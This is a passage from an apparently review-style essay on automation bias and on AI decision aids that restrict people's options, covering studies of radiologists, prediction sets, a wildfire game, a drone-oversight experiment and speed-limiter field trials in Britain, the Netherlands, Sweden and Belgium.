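These effects are large, and they occurred among specialists doing their own job. But the study compared right suggestions with wrong ones and included no readings without a suggestion, so part of the gap reflects how much the right suggestions helped. If a radiologist would rate 60% of the scans correctly by herself, 80% with right suggestions and 20% with wrong ones, the wrong suggestions account for 40 points of the 60-point gap and the right ones for the other 20. The AI was also simulated, and its record of ten correct answers followed by a 30% error rate would be unusual for a real product.

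Experience reduced the harm among radiologists but did not prevent it. In aviation, some research has found the opposite, with experienced pilots more prone to omission errors. This may be because radiologists who have read mammograms for years can form their own opinion to compare with the software's, while pilots who have flown for years with dependable automation have mostly learned to expect it to work.

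Large language models could make automation bias worse, because they give wrong answers in the same fluent, confident prose as right ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses when they used a leading language model. To show that fluency worsens the bias, researchers would have to give doctors the same wrong diagnosis in confident prose and as a bare label, and compare how often they accepted each.

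### Explanations can make it worse

Explanations meant to help people spot a system's bad reasoning can also make its advice more persuasive, whether or not the advice is right. Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), using an AI about as accurate as the people it advised. Participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative and answered questions from a law school admission test. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, and did not make the people and the AI together more accurate than showing only the AI's confidence did. A company that judged these explanations by how much users trusted or accepted the advice would have considered them successful.

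Explanations do help when they make checking easy. Vasconcelos and colleagues, in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), asked people to find the exit of a maze with an AI's help. As the effort explanation predicts, an explanation that was easy to check reduced over-reliance in hard mazes but made little difference in easy ones, where people could trace the route themselves with hardly more effort.

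The difference between the two studies suggests that, as a rule of thumb, an explanation is useful if checking it is easier than doing the task and if a wrong answer would fail the check. A line drawn through a maze meets both conditions, because anyone can see whether it crosses a wall. But when a system highlights the word "amazing" in a hotel review, the reader can confirm only that the word is there, which doesn't show whether a guest or a marketing agency wrote the review.

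### What reduces the bias

Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people have to think before they can accept its advice. The system may ask people for their own answer first, make them wait, or show its advice only when they request it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared these designs with ordinary explanations in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment with 199 participants. Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance but didn't eliminate it. It mainly helped people who enjoy demanding thought, and participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. A firm that tests several versions of a product and keeps the most popular one will therefore tend to discard the safeguard.

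Training moderately reduces commission errors, in which people follow an automated aid's wrong instructions. In Skitka's second experiment, 144 students flew the simulated flight alone or in pairs. One group heard that they *could* check the aid's instructions, another that they *must*, and a third learned about commission and omission errors and how to avoid them. Out of six wrong instructions, the first group followed an average of 3.84, the second 3.31 and the third 2.59. Learning about the errors therefore cut commission errors by about a third compared with the first group. Ordering students to check did not reduce them significantly.

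Two other measures in the same experiment made no difference: adding the word "Verify" to every instruction and adding a second person. The second person may have been a weak test, because he had to do 75 multiplication problems while he kept watch. It is also possible that the second person helped but each student left some of the watching to the other, so the two effects cancelled out.

Nothing Skitka tried reduced omission errors, not even teaching students about them and how to prevent them. Students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, whatever their instructions. One likely reason is that a missing instruction gives people no occasion to check. A trained student can catch a commission error by looking at the right gauge when the aid gives an instruction, but to catch an omission error she has to watch every gauge constantly for an event that may never come, which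 is the work the aid was meant to take over.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* concludes that countermeasures, including exposure to automation failures, have had little success. Making the system more accurate doesn't cure the bias either, since people defer more to a system that is rarely wrong, but it may still be worthwhile. Suppose a prescribing system misses 10 dangerous prescriptions in every 1,000 and doctors catch 6 of them, leaving 4. A better system misses only 2, but doctors have become less watchful and catch one in five, which leaves 1.6 on average. Patients are safer, but the doctors' weaker checking becomes dangerous if the system later deteriorates, for example because the hospital starts using new drugs that the system doesn't cover.

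Designers can also choose which errors the system makes. *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (2024) reports an experiment with 78 professional annotators who marked what had to be blurred in videos to protect people's privacy. One third worked without AI, one third had a restrained AI that suggested only what probably needed blurring, and the rest had a zealous AI that suggested anything that might need it. The annotators received their usual hourly pay, so they had no financial reason to rush. Those with the zealous AI found more items to blur and finished sooner. Deleting a wrong suggestion is easier than noticing an item nobody has pointed out, so it makes sense for a system to suggest too much when a miss is worse than a wrong suggestion.

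### When the system hides the answer

Unlike the zealous AI, a system that restricts choice removes options before the person sees them. Its mistakes therefore lead to omission errors, which the training and prompts in Skitka's study did not reduce. Skitka's students had accurate gauges on the same screen, but when a filter drops an option, the screen may show nothing to indicate that it is missing.

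For example, a 58-year-old man who has recently developed diabetes might see his doctor about tiredness and sore knuckles. He has haemochromatosis, an inherited disorder in which the body stores too much iron, and a blood test would point to it. The clinic's software compares his symptoms with several hundred conditions and displays the five most probable: type 2 diabetes, osteoarthritis, rheumatoid arthritis, an underactive thyroid and depression. It ranks haemochromatosis seventh, so the condition doesn't appear on the doctor's screen.

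If the software had named one wrong disease, the doctor might have noticed that it didn't fit. A list of five is harder to fault, because each entry explains some of the symptoms and two or three together explain them all. The doctor may examine the list carefully, order tests to tell the five conditions apart and settle on diabetes with osteoarthritis. She has searched for and weighed information, but only about the conditions the software listed.

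The harm this does depends on how firmly the software restricts her. These invented figures show how the errors can go unnoticed. Of 1,000 patients, 950 have a condition among the five, and 50 have one that the filter dropped.

| What the doctor uses | Correct when the condition is among the five (950 patients) | Correct when it is not (50 patients) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No software | 700 | 20 | 720 |
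| Full list with five highlighted | 800 | 12 | 812 |
| Five shown, with others allowed if she types them in | 800 | 5 | 805 |
| Five shown and no other answer accepted | 800 | 0 | 800 |

Every version of the software leads to more correct diagnoses than the doctor makes alone. Even the strictest version raises the total from 720 to 800, so a hospital that compared only totals would be pleased with it. The totals don't show the 20 patients who are misdiagnosed with the software but whom she would have diagnosed correctly by herself.

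Automation bias accounts for only some of those lost diagnoses. With the full list, the doctor misses 8 of the 20 because she doesn't read past the highlighted conditions. When the software hides the other conditions but accepts typed answers, she misses 15. These are omission errors too, since she could have typed the right condition if she had thought of it. In the strictest version she misses all 20, but in 5 of those cases she may think of the right answer and be unable to enter it, which is compliance rather than automation bias.

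Most of the remedies are less effective here. A prompt to verify would lead the doctor to recheck the five conditions, which are all reasonable. An explanation would cover why each one is on the list. Holding her accountable might make her more thorough, but she would not know where to look. She is also unlikely to learn from the mistake, because the man may see a different doctor by the time his liver begins to fail.

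A more promising approach is to ask the doctor to write down her own suspicions before the list appears. If she has written "haemochromatosis?", its absence from the screen can prompt her to ask why the software left it out. This works only for conditions she would have thought of unaided, which are 20 of the 50 in the example. For the other 30, the clinic could have the software display what it ruled out and how narrowly, so that she can still consider a condition ranked seventh.

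## Systems that narrow the list of options

Diagnosis software that shows a doctor only a short list of conditions can hide the right one. Some researchers still narrow people's options on purpose, because people often judge badly when to follow ordinary advice. If a system removes the least promising options and makes a person choose from the rest, that person no longer has to decide whether to accept its advice.

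### How a system builds the list

First, an AI model scores every option. A rule then removes the options that score too far below the best one, and the person picks from those that remain. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, use a rule with one adjustable number, ε (epsilon), which can be anything from 0 to 1. They rescale the scores to lie between 0 and 1 and keep an option if:

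score + small random boost ≥ best score − ε

Suppose the AI scores five options at 0.95, 0.90, 0.87, 0.60 and 0.20. If ε is 0.1, the cut-off is 0.85 and three options remain. If it is 0.4, the cut-off is 0.55 and four remain. Setting ε to 0 leaves only the top option (ignoring the random boost), so the AI in effect decides, while setting it to 1 leaves every option, so the person decides without help. The random boost is tiny and sometimes lets in an option just below the cut-off. Because of it, a small change in ε has only a small effect on average results, which makes the best ε easier to find.

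The length of the list varies between decisions even if ε stays the same. If one option scores far above the others, the person sees only that one, and if several score about the same, she sees them all. People therefore get a choice mainly when the AI's scores barely distinguish between the options.

Another common rule, conformal prediction, sets the cut-off so that the list contains the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains the usual procedure. For example, a clinic could test its software on 99 past patients whose diagnoses it knows. For each patient, it would record how far the software's probability for the right diagnosis fell short of 1, then sort these shortfalls from smallest to largest. If the 90th is 0.85, the software should list every diagnosis with a probability of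 at least 0.15. A new patient's shortfall is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the list will include the right diagnosis at least 90% of the time.

Hullman and colleagues stress that this guarantee holds on average over many cases, not for each patient. For example, if the list includes the right answer for 846 of 900 patients with common conditions, it can reach 90% overall while including the right answer for only 54 of 100 patients with rare conditions. The guarantee fails if new patients differ from those in the test. The list also doesn't show which entry is most likely.

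### When a shorter list helps

A person who must choose from the list can be right only if the right option is on it and she picks it. Her accuracy is therefore:

chance that the right option is on the list × chance that she picks it when it is there

A user's accuracy with a list of options is the chance that the list contains the right option multiplied by the chance that she picks it when it is there. The list helps if this product is higher than her accuracy without it. Suppose she is right 60% of the time unaided and picks the right option 80% of the time when it is on the list. If the list contains the right option 90% of the time, her accuracy rises to 72% (0.9 × 0.8). If it contains the right option only 70% of the time, her accuracy falls to 56% (0.7 × 0.8). To break even, the list must contain the right option 75% of the time (0.6 ÷ 0.8).

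Shortening a list makes it more likely to leave out the right option, but usually makes the right option easier to pick if it is there. The best length depends partly on how people choose. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) models two extremes, an expert who always recognises the right option if it is on the list and a guesser who picks from the list at random. Suppose a list of ten options is cut to three, and the shorter list contains the right option 90% of the time. The expert's accuracy falls from 100% to 90%, while the guesser's rises from 10% to 30%.

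Most people fall between these extremes, and a list that helps one person may hinder another. Suppose a clinic gives the 90% list to a trainee and a specialist. The trainee is the person in the first example, whose accuracy rises from 60% to 72%. The specialist is right 88% of the time alone. With the list, she picks the right answer 95% of the time when it is there, so her accuracy falls to 85.5%. If they see equal numbers of patients, the clinic's average rises from 74% to almost 79%, though the specialist's patients are worse off.

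### The wildfire game

Straitouri and colleagues tested their rule with a computer game about fighting a wildfire. The player sees a forest of 100 tiles, some of them burning. At each step she puts out one burning tile, and the fire then spreads at random to some neighbouring tiles. The game ends when nothing is burning, and the score is the number of healthy tiles left. The system fades some of the burning tiles, and the player can't select those.

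The researchers recruited 1,600 people, who played 16,000 games in total, with values of ε from 0 to 1. The AI that scored the tiles, a neural network trained on the game, played much better alone than people did. With the best values of ε, between about 0.08 and 0.12, people who used the system did 29.65% better than people who played without help and 2.31% better than the AI alone.

The researchers' measure is roughly the number of tiles lost to the fire, so 30% better presumably means about 30% fewer tiles lost. If so, the AI alone would have lost about 28% fewer than unaided players. Most of the improvement came from the AI, and letting people choose among its highest-scoring options added a little more. Even this small gain is notable because people advised by a better AI often end up less accurate than the AI.

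In theory, the best value of ε does at least as well on average as the person alone or the AI alone, because the two ends of the range correspond to those cases (again ignoring the random boost). A trial is needed to learn whether any value in between does better than both. To search efficiently, the researchers designed an algorithm that divides the range of ε into intervals, tests the middle value of each on real players, drops the intervals that do clearly worse, halves the others and repeats.

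Trying a bad value of ε in a game harms only virtual trees, whereas a hospital that searched the same way would treat some patients under settings that turn out to be harmful. The result also comes from a single toy game, and Straitouri and colleagues say studies of other, real tasks are needed.

### Lists that people may leave

In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) found in an earlier experiment that letting people choose an option outside the list made them less accurate, even though they could then correct cases in which the list was wrong.

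In one study, 2,751 participants made 194,407 judgments about what was in a set of blurry photographs, with 16 possible answers such as "bear", "oven" and "bicycle". Working alone, people were right 76.0% of the time and the AI 84.8%. In the strict version of the system, participants had to choose an answer from the system's shortened list. In the lenient version, they could also select "Other" and give an answer that wasn't on the list. Participants were more accurate with the strict version at every list setting that performed reasonably well.

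The lenient version, which lets people choose an answer outside the list, helps when the list lacks the right answer and they find it elsewhere, but does harm when they reject a right answer that is on the list. Suppose the list contains the right answer for 900 of 1,000 photographs. People who may leave the list find the right answer for 20 of the other 100, but they also leave it for 50 photographs that they would otherwise have got right. Overall, they get 30 fewer right than they would with a strict list.

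Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez explain their result similarly. With the lenient version, people found the right answer off the list less often than they failed when it was on the list. This comparison is a little unfair to the lenient version, because some of those failures came from choosing a wrong answer on the list, which people can also do in the strict version. The difference in accuracy between the versions is better evidence that leaving the list did more harm than good.

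The strict version may not work best in every setting. The participants were online recruits who were less accurate than the AI, so they had little basis for overruling it. In Gor and colleagues' trivia tournament, by contrast, experienced players seldom let AI agents talk them out of a right answer. Experienced people like these might do better if they can choose options outside the list. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez call for studies with experts such as doctors, but note that these would be expensive.

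### Counterfactual harm

*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) defines counterfactual harm as a case in which a person would be right alone but wrong with the system.

The strictest diagnosis software in the earlier example harmed 20 of 1,000 patients in this way, if it never misled the doctor about a condition on its list. It also kept her from misdiagnosing 100 others.

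This harm is difficult to measure because nobody can observe the same doctor making the same decision both with and without the list. The researchers get around this by assuming that someone who would find the right answer on a long list would also find it on a shorter list that still contains it. Under that assumption, harm occurs only when the doctor would have been right without the list and the list omits her answer. A clinic could therefore estimate the harm before using the system by recording doctors' unaided answers and checking how many of the right ones the list would have removed.

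That assumption is plausible but impossible to verify for individuals. Researchers can test a weaker assumption, that people do better *on average* with shorter lists that contain the right answer. This held in the photograph experiment, unless the pictures were very easy. But the weaker assumption gives only a range for the amount of harm, often a wide one.

The researchers applied their method to photographs like those in the strict and lenient experiment, using five AI models. Every setting that removed any options caused some harm, and there was a trade-off between harm and accuracy. They also developed a way to keep harm below a chosen limit, but a limit of 1% ruled out the most accurate settings.

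The list of options that leads to the most correct decisions can leave out the most likely option, as an example in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) shows. In medical terms, suppose that of 100 patients with similar symptoms, 40 have condition A, 35 have B and 25 have C. The doctor often confuses A with the other two but never confuses B with C. If she considers all three, she diagnoses about 49 patients correctly. If the system hides A, she correctly diagnoses all 60 patients with B or C but misdiagnoses all 40 with A, including about 13 whom she would otherwise have diagnosed correctly.

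Few hospitals would accept that list, and their reluctance seems reasonable. Accuracy counts every patient equally, but patients with A may have the most dangerous condition. The measure of counterfactual harm has a similar weakness because it treats all wrong answers as equally bad.

Letting doctors override the list would prevent some harm, but it might also introduce errors. The earlier example assumed that doctors would type in other conditions only when it helped, but the photograph experiment suggests that they would sometimes reject a right answer on the list too. A hospital might still prefer the lenient version, even if it is slightly less accurate, so that a doctor who is sure of a diagnosis can act on it.

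Newer designs build on the person's own suggestions. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), a person and an AI make the list together. The AI should rarely remove a right answer that the person proposed, and it should often add the right answer if she missed it. A doctor who correctly suspects haemochromatosis would usually see it on the final list, even if the software ranks it seventh.

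### The drone experiment

Narrowing people's options also affects how they feel about their work. In *Give Me a Choice*, Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024) asked 274 online participants to oversee a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos in which the drone ran into trouble, such as strong wind or a failing battery, and each time had up to seven seconds to choose what it should do. The screen always showed six actions, such as flying higher or landing immediately, but participants could select one, two, four or all six, depending on their group. The system greyed out the others as actions the AI did not recommend.

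After rounds one, five, nine and ten, participants rated their autonomy, how meaningful the task was and other aspects of it on a seven-point scale. The drone crashed in the tenth round no matter what they did, so the researchers measured accuracy over the first nine.

People with a single action saved more drones and decided faster than any other group. They also found the task less demanding than people with four or six actions did. But they felt less autonomous than every other group, and found the task less meaningful than people with two or six actions did. The difference in meaningfulness between the single-action and four-action groups was not statistically significant.

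Overall, people with two, four or six actions did not differ significantly in accuracy or speed, although those with six seem to have done worse at first than those with two. Having two actions raised perceived autonomy about as much as having six.

The gap in ratings between the single-action group and the groups with a choice grew over time, though not evenly. The table shows how many points higher the groups with a choice were, as estimated by the researchers' statistical model.

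| After round | Autonomy: two actions | Autonomy: four | Autonomy: six | Meaningfulness: two actions | Meaningfulness: four | Meaningfulness: six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

The ratings after the first round showed no statistically significant differences. By the fifth round, the gap in autonomy had at least doubled, but it then shrank for people with two actions. The gap in meaningfulness grew more steadily. The ratings after round ten are harder to interpret because everyone had just seen their drone crash.

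The number of actions had no significant effect on motivation. But participants used the system for only about ten minutes, and the researchers measured motivation by asking them whether they had fun. Their answers may reflect the novelty of the task and not how they would feel after doing it for a year.

The gain in accuracy doesn't show that restricting people to one action is generally a good idea, because the AI was always right in the nine scored rounds. Only one action could save the drone in each of those rounds, so people with more options could crash it by choosing the wrong one. People with one action could fail only by not pressing the button in time. If the AI had been right 60% of the time, they would have saved at most 60% of the drones. The experiment also gave people no chance to correct the AI, and the ability to do so is a major reason to have a human overseer.

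A second action made people feel more autonomous even though it was always wrong. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this by offering "pseudo-choices", which make people feel autonomous without giving them real influence. A company could, for example, add a useless second button to a system that makes all the important decisions. High ratings of autonomy are therefore weak evidence that people have a meaningful choice. Even the people with only one action rated their autonomy at about 4.3 out of 7 after the first round, slightly above the midpoint. They had never seen the versions with more choice, so they may not have realised how restricted they were.

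Among people who had a choice, those who felt more autonomous made more correct decisions, by about five percentage points for each point on the autonomy scale. Feeling autonomous may have helped them concentrate. But participants rated their autonomy after learning whether they had saved the drone, so success may have made them feel more autonomous.

### Longer studies

There seems to be no direct replication of the drone experiment, and longer studies of restricted choice are rare. The closest, by some of the same researchers, is *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026). It followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with statistics students. Each tutor had to give feedback on at least five conversations a week.

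The tutors mostly felt autonomous, but they found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their feedback made a difference. They also missed contact with students and other tutors. A new filter let them choose which conversations to focus on, which made the work more stimulating, but they were still unsure whether their feedback mattered.

The study did not vary how many options the tutors had, and eight people are too few for a statistical test, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the drone experiment. But it suggests another reason why work with an AI can lose its meaning. The tutors had plenty of freedom in what to write, but they couldn't see its effects. The drone overseers with one action saw immediately whether the drone survived, but had no real part in deciding how to save it. Giving people more options might help those overseers but not the tutors.

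*The impact of restricting 'what', 'when' and 'how' decisions on experienced agency* (Vernhout, Marien and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes limits on what people do from limits on when and how they do it. The drone experiment varied only what people could do, and gave every group the same seven seconds. At work, an automated system may restrict all three, and people may respond in ways that a short experiment can't capture. In one case study, for example, loan officers altered the data they entered to influence an AI's decisions.

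### Who decides when to trust the AI

With ordinary advice, the user has to judge whether to trust the AI for each decision. A strict list mostly removes that problem, but the designer has to decide how far to trust the AI's scores to rule options out. In the wildfire game, this meant choosing ε. A designer who sets ε too low relies too much on the AI, and this affects every user.

Designers are in some ways better placed to make this judgment because they can compare thousands of decisions with their outcomes, while a doctor may never learn that a diagnosis was wrong. The photograph experiment supports letting designers make it, at least when the AI is more accurate than the people using it.

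But the designer has to choose a rule in advance, without seeing the patient. The doctor may notice something that the software cannot record, such as a patient's hesitation when asked about alcohol. Straitouri and colleagues used the same value of ε throughout the wildfire game, and suggest that varying it with the situation might improve results. The designer would still have to know when the AI is unreliable.

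A rule that works at first may also stop working as people adapt to it. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) considers conversations in which an AI revises a person's list several times. Each revision can change what the person proposes next, so researchers can't find the right settings from data collected in advance. Something similar could happen over months with a simple list. If doctors gradually put less effort into choosing from it, they will be less likely to pick the right option, and a list that once helped them may begin to do harm.

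Strict lists make such problems harder to detect. If doctors can enter only the conditions on the list, the hospital's records will never show what else they suspected. In the lenient version, a sudden increase in "Other" answers could warn the designer of a problem, such as a new disease in the area. A hospital that uses strict lists could get a similar warning by asking doctors to record their own diagnosis for a random sample of patients before they see the list. Once it learned the true diagnoses, it could compare the doctors' accuracy with and without the list and estimate how many patients the list had harmed.

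## Dependence: what happens when the restriction is removed

While a restrictive system is running, it is hard to tell what people would do without it. Evidence of dependence therefore has to come from removing the system, which is the most direct test, or from a similar loss, such as a breakdown.

### The removal test

A good removal test measures people before they have the system, while they have it and after they lose it. Comparing only the last two is misleading, because losing any useful system makes things worse. Suppose a driver exceeds the speed limit for 40% of the distance she drives, for 10% once she has a limiter, and for 40% again when she loses it. Removal has cost 30 percentage points, but she drives no worse than she did at the start. If the final figure were 50%, the limiter would have left her worse than it found her. In general:

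cost of removal = benefit while in use + lasting damage

For this driver the cost is 30 + 0 if she returns to 40%, and 30 + 10 if she rises to 50%.

The test also needs a comparison group if people would have changed anyway. For example, a trainee whose skill is unchanged after a year with an AI may have missed a year's learning.

Removing the restriction can have four results. People may revert to what they did before the system was introduced. They may have lost skill, so that they now do worse even when they try. They may have lost the habit of checking, like a driver who can read a speed limit sign but no longer looks for one. Or they may feel distress, even if their performance doesn't change.

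A lost skill and a lost habit can look the same in performance records, but a reminder helps to tell them apart. For example, a driver who slows down as soon as a passenger mentions the speed limit has lost only the habit.

Whether the system restricted people or only assisted them also matters. Removing an AI that answers maths questions takes an option away from its users, but removing a speed limiter gives a driver one back. If she then speeds again, she may be doing what she wanted all along. She meets the definition of dependence, but in a weak sense, because the road safety authority relies on the limiter more than she does.

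### The British trial

The most complete test of how people drive after a speed limiter is switched off took place in Leeds and Leicestershire. *Overall Field Trial Results* (Lai, Chorlton and Carsten, 2007) covers 79 drivers who each had a car fitted with a limiter for six months. The limiter was off for the first month, on for the next four and off again for the last. Drivers could override it by pressing a button on the steering wheel or pushing the accelerator all the way down. The table shows the share of distance they drove above the speed limit.

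| Speed limit | Month before | Four months with limiter | Month after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 43.2% | 42.4% | 46.8% |
| 30 mph | 39.5% | 35.0% | 39.0% |
| 40 mph | 28.4% | 23.9% | 28.5% |
| 50 mph | 27.8% | 24.1% | 28.7% |
| 60 mph | 6.8% | 5.7% | 7.6% |
| 70 mph | 31.3% | 24.5% | 33.0% |

The limiter significantly reduced speeding on roads with limits of 30, 40, 50 and 70 mph. Once it was off, speeding returned to about its old level. The first and last months did not differ significantly on any type of road, so the drivers did not end up speeding measurably more than before.

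Drivers with a limiter still broke the 30 mph limit for 35% of the distance, partly because they sometimes overrode the limiter. The engineers had also given it some slack so that cars could reach the limit uphill, which let them go slightly over it on flat roads and downhill. The limiter mainly reduced the higher speeds. On 30 mph roads, the 85th percentile speed (the speed that drivers stay at or below 85% of the time) fell from 34.7 to 32.2 mph, then went back up to 34.8.

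Drivers overrode the limiter for 8% of the distance on 30 mph roads and 16% on 70 mph roads, and did so more often as they gained experience with it. Men, younger drivers and people who had said beforehand that they intended to speed overrode it most. Lai and colleagues conclude that the drivers who most need the limiter tend to use it least.

The drivers' satisfaction with the limiter dipped after a month of use, then rose, and was highest a month after the limiter was switched off. Only the difference between the lowest and highest ratings was statistically significant, so the trial doesn't show that drivers ended up more satisfied than they had expected to be. Their ratings of the limiter's usefulness did not change significantly.

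In other answers at the end of the trial, drivers expressed weaker intentions to speed and reported fewer driving violations than at the start. But the cars' recorders showed that they were speeding about as much as before. They had become less likely to believe speeding would save them time, but more likely to believe it would make them feel good.

The researchers asked the last three of the four groups of drivers about using limiters in future. Of these drivers, 54% would have a limiter in their own car if its use were voluntary, 62% approved of making carmakers fit it to all new cars, and 56% approved of making every driver use it. People who had intended to speed were less keen to install one (45%, compared with 65% of the others). On average, drivers would pay £111 for a limiter, though 29% of those who answered would pay nothing. These figures are good evidence of acceptance but much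 weaker evidence of attachment, because someone who wants every driver to have a limiter may mostly be thinking about other people's driving.

### The Tilburg trial

The Dutch trial in Tilburg used a stricter limiter, which drivers could overrule only with an emergency button. Katteler asked the 120 drivers four times whether they were for or against it. Several months before they got the car, 84% were in favour. This fell to 73% shortly before they got it and 65% while they were driving with the limiter. Two months after they had given the car back, it was 68%.

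From these figures alone, experience seems to have put people off. But Katteler also surveyed three comparison groups of about 120 people each: other residents of the same district, people elsewhere in Tilburg and people in other towns in the province. Before the trial, the drivers' neighbours were nearly as enthusiastic as the drivers, while only about 54% of people outside the district were in favour.

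Katteler thinks that publicity and attention had inflated support in the district before he first measured it, and that support fell as the attention and novelty wore off. He compares this to the Hawthorne effect, named after a factory near Chicago where workers' output rose whenever researchers changed the lighting, apparently because of the attention. More than half of the decline in drivers' support came before they had driven a limited car. Katteler therefore takes 54% as their real starting point, so he counts a rise of 11 points instead of a fall of 19.

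That substitution is open to question because the people outside the district differed from the drivers. For example, more of them were men, and fewer admitted to speeding often on 30 km/h streets. Katteler found that these differences did not explain the gap in support, but there may have been others he did not measure.

Katteler's team randomly assigned households in the district either to drive a car with a limiter or to serve as the first comparison group, which allows a better comparison because it needs no assumed starting point. Both groups ended up with about 65% in favour. Driving with a limiter for six weeks therefore seems to have had little effect on acceptance beyond that of hearing about the trial and sharing the road with limited cars.

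Support for the limiter had fallen among both the drivers and the neighbours since the first survey. Yet 58% of the drivers who answered said that experience had made them appreciate it more, and 15% said less. Among the neighbours, 48% also said they had come to appreciate it more. People may not be very good at judging how their own opinions have changed.

The change after removal, from 65% to 68%, is about four drivers out of 120. It doesn't suggest that drivers missed the limiter or were particularly glad to be rid of it. Katteler's paper covers only attitudes, so it doesn't show whether they went back to speeding.

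### Lund and Ghent

In a trial in Lund, Sweden, drivers drove their usual cars with an accelerator pedal that pushed back at the speed limit. To go faster, they had to press three to five times harder than normal. Adell (2007), in *Drivers' Evaluations of the Active Accelerator Pedal in a Real-Life Trial*, reports that 281 drivers started the trial and 197 finished it, after six to twelve months with the pedal.

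Drivers said the pedal made it easier to keep to the limit and made them much less likely to be fined. They also enjoyed driving less and felt they were holding up the traffic behind them. Their enjoyment fell further and their stress rose between the first month and the end of the trial. Equipment malfunctions, which two thirds of drivers reported, caused some of this. Drivers whose pedals worked properly reported no significant increase in stress or irritation.

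The Lund trial also provides the best evidence of drivers losing the habit of checking speed limits. The pedal was programmed with speed limits only inside the city. Outside it, drivers had to set a limit by hand or go without, so each trip out of town was a small test of removing the automatic limit. Observers who rode with them found that they had begun to forget to adjust their speed when the limit changed. They forgot to speed up as well as to slow down, which suggests inattention rather than a wish to drive fast. The drivers also reported becoming less aware of speed limits outside the city as the trial went on. Adell suggests that they had handed over responsibility to the system.

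The Lund researchers measured speeds before and during the trial but not after it, so they could not test whether drivers went back to their old speeds. They did find that the pedal became less effective over time. Hjälmdahl's *Who needs ISA anyway?* reports that the average speed on main roads with a 70 km/h limit fell from 74.5 km/h to 68.5 km/h in the first month, but rose to 70.8 km/h by the last.

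The trial in Ghent, which used the same kind of pedal, did record drivers after the pedal was switched off. *Driving with intelligent speed adaptation* (Vlassenroot, Broekx and colleagues, 2007) reports that drivers exceeded the limit for 13.1% of the distance with the pedal on and 16.3% afterwards. A recording problem had spoiled the measurements from before the trial, so nobody knows whether 16.3% was a return to the drivers' old behaviour. The dashboard still displayed the speed limit after the pedal was switched off, which may have reduced the difference.

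As in Britain, satisfaction was higher after the trial than during it. The owners of the 20 private cars could then choose whether to keep the pedal, and 15 kept it. They called it helpful, comfortable and relaxing. This is closer to evidence of attachment than anything in the other trials, because the owners had a choice.

The owners may have had simpler reasons for keeping the pedal, though. They had volunteered by answering advertisements, and keeping it may have been less trouble than having it taken out. They also used it in ways that had little to do with being restricted. Drivers often rested a foot on the resisting pedal, and some said that on roads with a 120 km/h limit they set it to 130 and used it as a kind of cruise control. They may have valued that function without being attached to the device.

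### Why the trials disagree about feelings

The British researchers asked how satisfying the limiter was, Katteler asked whether people were for or against it, and Adell asked how it affected their enjoyment of driving. A driver could support the limiter, find it fairly satisfying and still enjoy driving less. The British drivers gave similarly mixed answers. They still felt under more time pressure than before the trial while their satisfaction was recovering.

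The trials also surveyed drivers at different times. Satisfaction in Britain and Ghent was highest after the device had been switched off, when drivers no longer had to put up with impatient traffic behind them. The final questionnaire in Lund concerned driving with the pedal. Rationalization, in which people come to see an unavoidable restriction more favourably, does not obviously explain ratings that peak once the restriction has gone. The drivers may have forgotten some of the irritation. Looking back fondly on a limiter is also different from feeling distress at losing it, which has been reported far more often with withdrawn chatbots.

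Because participants volunteered, the limiters may have seemed more popular in the trials than they would be with the public. In Lund, 71% of those who started the trial already liked the idea of such a device. The British researchers reduced this problem by recruiting similar numbers of people who did and did not intend to speed.

Dropouts probably had a similar effect, since people who hate a device are likely to leave. Hjälmdahl had usable speed records for 200 of the Lund drivers, 28 of whom dropped out early. Before they got the pedal, those 28 averaged 78.7 km/h on main roads with a 70 km/h limit, compared with 73.9 km/h for the others. If the drivers who stayed were the more contented ones, the decline in their enjoyment is more surprising.

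Drivers' initial opinions of the device made surprisingly little difference to whether they finished the trial. From Adell's figures, 132 of the 198 drivers who began in favour of it finished (67%), as did 27 of the 41 who began against it (66%). How fast people liked to drive seems to be a better guide to who gave up.

### Limiters that drivers can switch off

European law requires a much weaker device than the one in Tilburg. Intelligent speed assistance has been compulsory in new car models since July 2022 and in all new cars since July 2024, but it only has to warn drivers, and they can switch it off on any trip.

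In a small British study, *Would those who need ISA, use it?*, Jamson (2006) tested a speed limiter with 18 drivers, ten in a simulator and eight on real roads. The limiter was on at the start of every drive, but drivers could turn it off and on as they liked. They used it for about half of their driving time. In the simulator, having it available cut serious speeding in urban areas by about 30% but made no difference on faster roads. On real roads, drivers tended to keep up with the traffic around them, and those who said they enjoyed speeding used the limiter less.

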